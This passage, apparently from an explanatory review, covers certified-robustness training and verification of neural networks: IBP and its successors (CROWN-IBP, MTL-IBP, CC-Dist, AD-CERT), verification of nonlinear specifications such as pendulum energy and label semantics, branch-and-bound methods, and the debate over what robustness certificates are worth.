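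The other two changes helped less. For the small network at the same MNIST radius, the new loss and the merged layer together cut the median verified error from 30.09% to 24.94%. Moving to a large network cut it further, to 16.33%. Training larger networks was practical because IBP takes so little compute. One pass through the MNIST training set took 3.5 seconds with the small network, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and 2 minutes for an improved version of Wong and Kolter's method.

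| Dataset and $\epsilon$ | Ordinary error | Verified error | Best earlier verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.23% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 14.82% | 37.60% | 37.56% (PVT) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 49.98% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 67.96% | 73.33% (PVT, at 7.65/255) |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 84.04% | 93.87% | – |

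With 1,000 labels, a network that ignores the image has an error of 99.9%, so the ImageNet figure is better than it looks. The authors knew of no earlier proofs about robustness on ImageNet.

Gowal and colleagues checked their networks with an exact mixed-integer solver, except on ImageNet, while PVT's errors came from the dual bound, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. The solver explains little of the difference on MNIST, where the interval bound alone gives IBP a verified error of 2.92%, well below PVT's 4.44%. It matters more on SVHN, where the interval bound gives 39.35% and IBP matches PVT only with the solver.

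Computing power is a more serious complication. The large network had 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10, and Gowal and colleagues trained it for 3,200 passes through the data on specialized Google chips. PVT had used a much smaller network and 240 passes. With 350 passes, IBP reached 71.70% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, not far from PVT. A good part of IBP's advantage therefore came from needing little enough computation to allow much more training.

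### How a network adapts to a loose bound

Interval bounds are usually loose on a network trained without them. They can still work in training because their looseness depends on the weights, which training changes.

In the toy network from the first section, the wrong label scores 0.2 below the right one for every positive $x$, but the interval bound is too loose to prove it at $\epsilon = 0.1$. A second network could give the wrong label a constant score of 0 and the right label a constant score of 0.2. The difference is the same for positive $x$, but the interval bound is now exact. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores, so the ordinary training loss at positive $x$ is the same for both networks, while the worst-case loss is lower for the second.

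The same thing happens in real networks. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the interval bound gives the IBP network a verified error of 68.44%, close to the solver's 67.96%. At 2/255 the gap is wider, 55.88% against 49.98%, so the adaptation is less complete at small radii.

Gowal and colleagues inferred that IBP strongly limits what a network can represent, because the first-layer filters of IBP networks had very few large weights. Larger networks make up for this, but their intervals can become extremely wide early in training. Gowal's team suggested starting with tighter bounds that are slower to compute, even though their main argument was that tighter bounds weren't necessary.

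### Whether tighter bounds help

Huan Zhang and colleagues, including Gowal and Stanforth, took up this suggestion in CROWN-IBP (2020). The method bounds the hidden layers with intervals and the output with CROWN's linear bounds, then shifts from the CROWN bound to the plain interval bound as $\epsilon$ rises.

Using tight relaxations throughout training has mostly produced worse networks than using IBP. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the loosest relaxations being smoother and more continuous. CROWN, for example, bounds an undecided ReLU from below by a line of slope 0 or 1, depending on the neuron's interval, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the slope and make the bound jump. Gradient descent follows local slopes, so a bound that is excellent for a fixed network may work badly for training it. Some recent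 work tries to smooth the loss, since networks trained with tighter relaxations could in theory represent more.

The best evidence on CROWN-IBP comes from Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They tuned each method automatically, with 300 training runs per method and benchmark. Like most later authors, they report accuracy, which is 100% minus the error. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached a verified accuracy of 60.94%, against 55.99% for IBP, and its ordinary accuracy was also higher. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached a verified accuracy of 34.41%, against 35.35% for IBP. The best settings at 8/255 used almost no CROWN by the end of training, while those at 2/255 kept more of it. The general claim that tighter bounds train worse is therefore too strong, because they do help at small radii, where IBP is loosest.

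### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

Most of the progress since then has come from a different direction. IBP trains on an upper limit of the worst loss, and adversarial training on a lower limit, the loss on the worst image an attack finds. MTL-IBP, from a 2024 paper by De Palma and colleagues including Dvijotham and Stanforth, adds the two:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{IBP}}.$$

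Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds over a small box around the attacked image instead of over the whole set. Neither loss is a valid bound on the worst case, but this is acceptable because a complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN provides the proof after training, and it can verify networks that interval bounds alone cannot.

Two papers from 2026 add distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network, accurate but practically impossible to verify. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to match the teacher's activations before the last layer. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), the student receives an attacked image and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to the original, while a separate IBP term keeps the student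 verifiable. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, their teacher had an ordinary accuracy of 88.67% and withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41% of images, but the verifier could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student, AD-CERT, had an ordinary accuracy about nine points lower but was provably right on 65.08% of images.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results as ordinary accuracy, then verified accuracy.

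| Method | $\epsilon$ = 2/255 | $\epsilon$ = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, as published in 2018 | 70.16% / 50.02% | 49.49% / 32.04% |
| IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
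| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |

At the smaller radius, 2/255, the newer methods beat IBP by about nine points of verified accuracy and ten or more of ordinary accuracy. How they rank against each other is less certain. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own setup, its verified accuracy fell to 59.80%, but they used settings chosen for AD-CERT and acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

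At 8/255, methods based on interval bounds have hardly improved. AD-CERT leads tuned IBP by 0.49 points, and Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 as noise. The tuned IBP benefits from later improvements in initialization, regularization and verifiers, but its loss is essentially the same as in 2018.

SortNet, which performs best at this radius, has an architecture that prevents any score from changing by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the right label leads by more than $2\epsilon$, the proof is complete without relaxations or multipliers. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

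On 64×64 ImageNet at 1/255, CC-Dist reaches 28.62% ordinary and 14.12% verified accuracy. IBP had managed 15.96% and 6.13% in 2018.

All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use to report results. Kaulen and colleagues did so too, to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the tuning on CIFAR-10 with images held back from the training set, every method had worse test results at 2/255.

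## Proving properties that are not linear: physics, label meaning and sums of digits

The bounds in the earlier papers apply to specifications that are linear functions of a network's outputs. In February 2019, Qin and colleagues, including Dvijotham and Gowal, worked out how to verify three properties that don't fit this form.

One concerns a damped pendulum, which loses energy to friction and never gains any. A network takes the pendulum's current state and predicts its state a tenth of a second later. For a pendulum of mass $m$ and length $l$, at height $h$ and with angular velocity $\omega$, the energy is

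$$E = mgh + \tfrac{1}{2} m l^2 \omega^2,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The predicted state must not have more energy than the current one. This condition contains squares, and it compares the output with the input, whereas the linear form $c^\top f(x) + d$ contains only outputs.

Another property concerns the meaning of labels. Mistaking a cat for a dog is less serious than mistaking it for a truck. Give each label $j$ a distance $d_j$ from the true label, with zero for the true label itself, and require the expected distance to stay below a threshold $\tau$:

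$$\sum_j P(j|x)\, d_j \le \tau, \qquad P(j|x) = \frac{e^{y_j}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}.$$

The formula on the right is the softmax, which turns the scores $y$ into probabilities. A linear specification can require that "truck" never outscores "cat", but it cannot weight each possible mistake by its probability.

The last property concerns a system that reads several handwritten digits and adds them up. The expected error of the sum must stay small. For two digits there are 100 possible readings, and the probability of each is a product of two softmax probabilities. (The 2018 digit-sum experiment used only the predicted digits, so it avoided these products.)

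### Convex-relaxable specifications

Suppose a specification has the form $F(x, y) \le 0$, where $y = f(x)$ is the network's output, and let $z = F(x, y)$. Qin and colleagues call the specification convex-relaxable if an efficient procedure can find a bounded convex set $\mathcal{C}$ that contains every triple $(x, y, z)$ with $x$ in $S$ and $y$ within the network's output bounds. The verifier then maximizes $z$ over $\mathcal{C}$, using the triangle relaxation for each ReLU. This problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the maximum. The resulting bound is sound but may be loose, because $\mathcal{C}$ can be much larger than the set of true triples.

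For label meaning, first multiply both sides by the softmax's denominator, which is always positive. The specification becomes

$$F = \sum_j e^{y_j} (d_j - \tau) \le 0.$$

Then replace each exponential with a new variable $\alpha$ that may lie anywhere between the curve and the chord joining its two ends:

$$e^{y} \le \alpha \le e^{l} + \frac{e^{u} - e^{l}}{u - l}\,(y - l).$$

For a score between 0 and 1, the curve's height at the midpoint is 1.65 and the chord's is 1.86. Labels farther away than $\tau$ have positive coefficients, so maximizing $F$ raises their $\alpha$ to the chord. Nearer labels have negative coefficients, so it lowers their $\alpha$ to the curve.

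Here is an example with three labels and a threshold of 0.23.

| Label | Distance | Score range | Coefficient | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 3 to 4 | −0.23 | $-0.23e^3 = -4.62$ |
| Near | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | −0.13 | $-0.13e^0 = -0.13$ |
| Far | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.77 | $0.77e^1 = 2.09$ |

The total is about −2.66, which proves the specification. If the true label's score lies between 1 and 2 instead, its largest contribution is −0.63, so the total rises to about +1.34 and the proof fails. The specification may still hold, because the method is incomplete. The chord adds no slack here because every maximum is at an end of the interval, where the chord meets the curve. It can add slack once the solver takes the network's weights into account, because these may rule out the extreme combinations and leave the maximum inside the interval.

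For the pendulum, collect the number 1, the inputs and the outputs in one vector $v$. Any quadratic function of the inputs and outputs is a weighted sum of products $v_i v_j$, so it is linear in the matrix $X = vv^\top$ that holds these products. The equation $X = vv^\top$ is not convex, and Qin and colleagues replace it with weaker conditions:

- Each square $X_{ii}$ lies between $v_i^2$ and the chord $(l_i + u_i)v_i - l_i u_i$.
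- Each product obeys the inequalities that follow from the bounds. For example, $(v_i - l_i)(v_j - l_j)$ cannot be negative.
- The matrix $X - vv^\top$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that $w^\top (X - vv^\top) w \ge 0$ for every vector $w$.

The chord is above the true square by at most $(u - l)^2/4$, so halving the range cuts the worst error by a factor of four.

The semidefinite condition requires a lot of computation. The label-meaning problem needs only linear programming, which took 3 to 10 seconds per image on a network with 860,000 parameters. The semidefinite solver was much slower, even though the pendulum network had just 120 parameters. In a test on one of the pendulum networks, Qin and colleagues verified only 0.9 percentage points more of the test states with the condition at small radii, and 4.8 points more at larger ones.

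### How tight the proofs were

Qin and colleagues compared the share of test inputs they could verify with the share on which a PGD attack, restarted 20 times, found no violation. A small gap between the two means a tight proof.

The label-meaning test on CIFAR-10 used distances between labels from WordNet, a database that organizes English words by meaning. "Cat" is 0.13 from "dog" and 0.28 from "truck". The threshold of 0.23 separates distances within a group (animals or vehicles) from distances across groups. At radii up to 6/255, the gap was under 0.9 points.

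That is tight, but the specification is very easy to satisfy. No distance exceeds 0.28, so a network can violate it only by giving at least 82% of its probability to wrong labels. Under the published distances, a network that gave all ten labels equal probability on every image would always satisfy it.

For sums of two digits, with an expected error of at most 1, Qin and colleagues report a gap under 1.5 points at radii up to 2/255 and about 13 points at 6/255. Their appendix gives 4.2 and 19.9 points for what appears to be the same experiment. With four digits, the gap at 2/255 was 26.1 points. They suspect that the products of probabilities widen the gap. This is plausible because a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum. The sum has a wider range than each score alone, so a chord bounds the exponential less tightly.

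The pendulum's state has only three dimensions, so they could compare the relaxation with an exhaustive search over a grid of 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, the relaxation verified 70.00% of test states, and the search found no violation for 73.98%. At 0.06, the gap grew to 22.05 percentage points. The relaxation was about ten times faster. The search is not a proof, because a violation could lie between grid points.

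### Models A and B

Qin and colleagues also wanted to know whether verification can reveal faults that ordinary testing misses. For each property, they trained two networks, A and B, with A satisfying the specification more often.

At a radius of 0.06, they verified the energy specification on 64.16% of test states for pendulum model A and 34.53% for model B. They then had each network predict 200 steps ahead by feeding its predictions back in. Model A's predictions followed the simulated pendulum closely and came to rest, while model B's kept swinging. Model B would have looked better in ordinary testing, because its average single-step error was 0.054, compared with 0.072 for A.

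For label meaning, the verified share was 93.5% for model A and 84.3% for model B. Qin and colleagues blended photographs of an airplane, a ship and a truck, and mapped the labels each network gave the blends. Model A's labels were more consistent in meaning, with less confusion between vehicles and animals.

One pair of networks per property is weak evidence that a higher verified share predicts better behavior, because the networks in each pair were trained differently. Pendulum model A was trained with extra penalties for getting the energy wrong and for gaining energy, which could have both raised its verified share and made its long predictions steadier. In the CIFAR-10 pair, A was trained for robustness at 8/255 and B at 2/255. A better test would use many networks with the same training objective and include a check that takes less computation, such as counting how often a network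 gains energy on unperturbed states. The pendulum pair does show that the worse model can score better on a standard test.

The pendulum numbers are also inconsistent with Qin and colleagues' statement that they measured tightness on model A. Adding the gap of 22.05 points at radius 0.06 to A's verified share of 64.16% gives an exhaustive result of 86.21%. But that result cannot exceed the 73.98% found at radius 0.02, because a larger radius only adds states that might violate the specification. Model B's verified share of 34.53% would be consistent with this limit, so the tightness figures may come from B.

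### Multipliers that are functions

The network is deterministic in all three properties. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, including Dvijotham and Gowal, 2021) allows the network, the input or both to be random. A Bayesian neural network, for example, draws its weights from a probability distribution. One of the paper's specifications requires a network to have low average confidence on an image unlike its training data.

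They return to Lagrangian duality but replace each layer's list of multipliers with a function $\lambda_k$ of that layer's values $x_k$. Each hidden layer then contributes

$$\max_{x_k} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) \,\big|\, x_k\big] - \lambda_k(x_k) \Big)$$

to the bound. When the real network runs, the $\lambda$ terms of neighboring layers cancel on average, so every choice of functions gives a valid bound. If the functions are linear, this is the 2018 dual again.

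Berrada and colleagues prove that the best functions give the exact answer whenever the specification concerns an expected value. In theory, this removes the limit of ordinary multipliers. In the earlier example with a true maximum of 2, no linear multipliers could bring the bound below 3, but suitable functions would give exactly 2. However, evaluating the bound with those functions is as hard as solving the original problem. In practice, Berrada and colleagues used linear functions, sometimes with an added exponential term.

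They also found an exact way to handle the softmax in the last step, instead of approximating it with a chord. The exact method's running time grows as $3^d$ for $d$ labels. Ten labels give about 59,000 cases, which a cluster can process in milliseconds, but a thousand labels would be infeasible.

On Bayesian networks trained on MNIST, the method raised the share of images verified as robust from 60.2% to 74.6% in one setting, but took almost nine extra minutes of computation. The results for detecting unfamiliar images were weaker. They were measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. For a CIFAR-10 network with dropout, which switches off neurons at random, the guaranteed AUC rose from 0% to 29%. Guessing gives 50%, so this doesn't guarantee that the detector is better than chance.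 The method also requires distributions with bounded range, and a wrong model of the randomness can make a system look more reliable than it is.

### Branching on curved functions

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) treats a non-linear specification as extra layers of the network. Its method, GenBaB, bounds squares, products and sines in the specification just as it bounds the network's activation functions, and can split any of them into cases.

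A sine or a square stays curved after a split, unlike a ReLU, but straight lines fit each half more closely than the whole curve. GenBaB chooses the split point that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines. It computes these points in advance and stores them in a table.

On a small CIFAR-10 network with sine activations, Shi and colleagues verified 60 of 100 hard problems, compared with 4 without branching. They also tested a network that plans the output of electric power plants, where the specification includes non-linear constraints such as power balance. Of 23 problems, an attack found a violation in one and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without branching, they proved 16. Splitting only the ReLUs, with the same rule for choosing neurons, proved 21, so most of the gain here didn't need the new kind of split.

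GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, and some of its uses resemble the pendulum test. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that must fall as a controlled system moves, which proves that the system settles. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team says its newest technique cut problem size and running time by more than half on neural Lyapunov functions. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies similar linear bounds to functions that prove a system stays within a safe region. Its method handles much larger networks than earlier SMT-based tools. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses branch and bound on feedback systems controlled by neural networks.

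### What a proof about small perturbations is worth

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A certificate in this literature proves that no change to the input within some radius alters the predicted label, but it doesn't prove that the label is right. For example, a useless classifier that gives every image the same label would be certified on every image.

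Suppose a verifier certifies predictions at a radius of 0.1, and an attacker changes an image by 0.3. The altered image may lie far enough inside the wrong class that the verifier certifies the wrong prediction. Attackers can also rotate the image or use published certificates to learn where not to search. Cullen and colleagues worry most about "security theater", in which people who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other protections.

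Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, had already defended certification. They regard robustness to small perturbations as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and they point out that a proof also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. They prove two results about attackers who stay within the radius:

- Verified accuracy over the whole distribution of inputs, which a test set only estimates, is also a floor on accuracy under attack, provided that the true classes are far enough apart.
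- If a deployed model certifies each input it receives, every certified prediction is the same as the one for the original, unaltered input.

The second result is consistent with the claim that attacked images can have certificates, because it assumes that the attacker stayed within the radius and allows the prediction on the original image to be wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds under that assumption. The two sides disagree over how often the assumption holds and what users will take a certificate to mean. They are closer on practical value than their titles suggest. Mangal and colleagues admit that the field's practical impact is unclear and that few people use certified defenses, while Cullen and colleagues think certificates could still help in high-stakes settings if the problems they list are solved.

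These objections are weaker against a specification like the pendulum's, because $S$ can represent the states a machine might be in, with no attacker involved, and engineers may know that range of states well.

Both kinds of proof depend on correct software. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in an existing certifier: two programming bugs and a weakness caused by floating-point arithmetic. One bug made the certifier greatly overestimate the robustness of models with small weights, so someone could publish such a model online and mislead anyone who checked it with that certifier. The paper presents a new certifier that avoids floating-point arithmetic and has a formal proof that rules out all three flaws.
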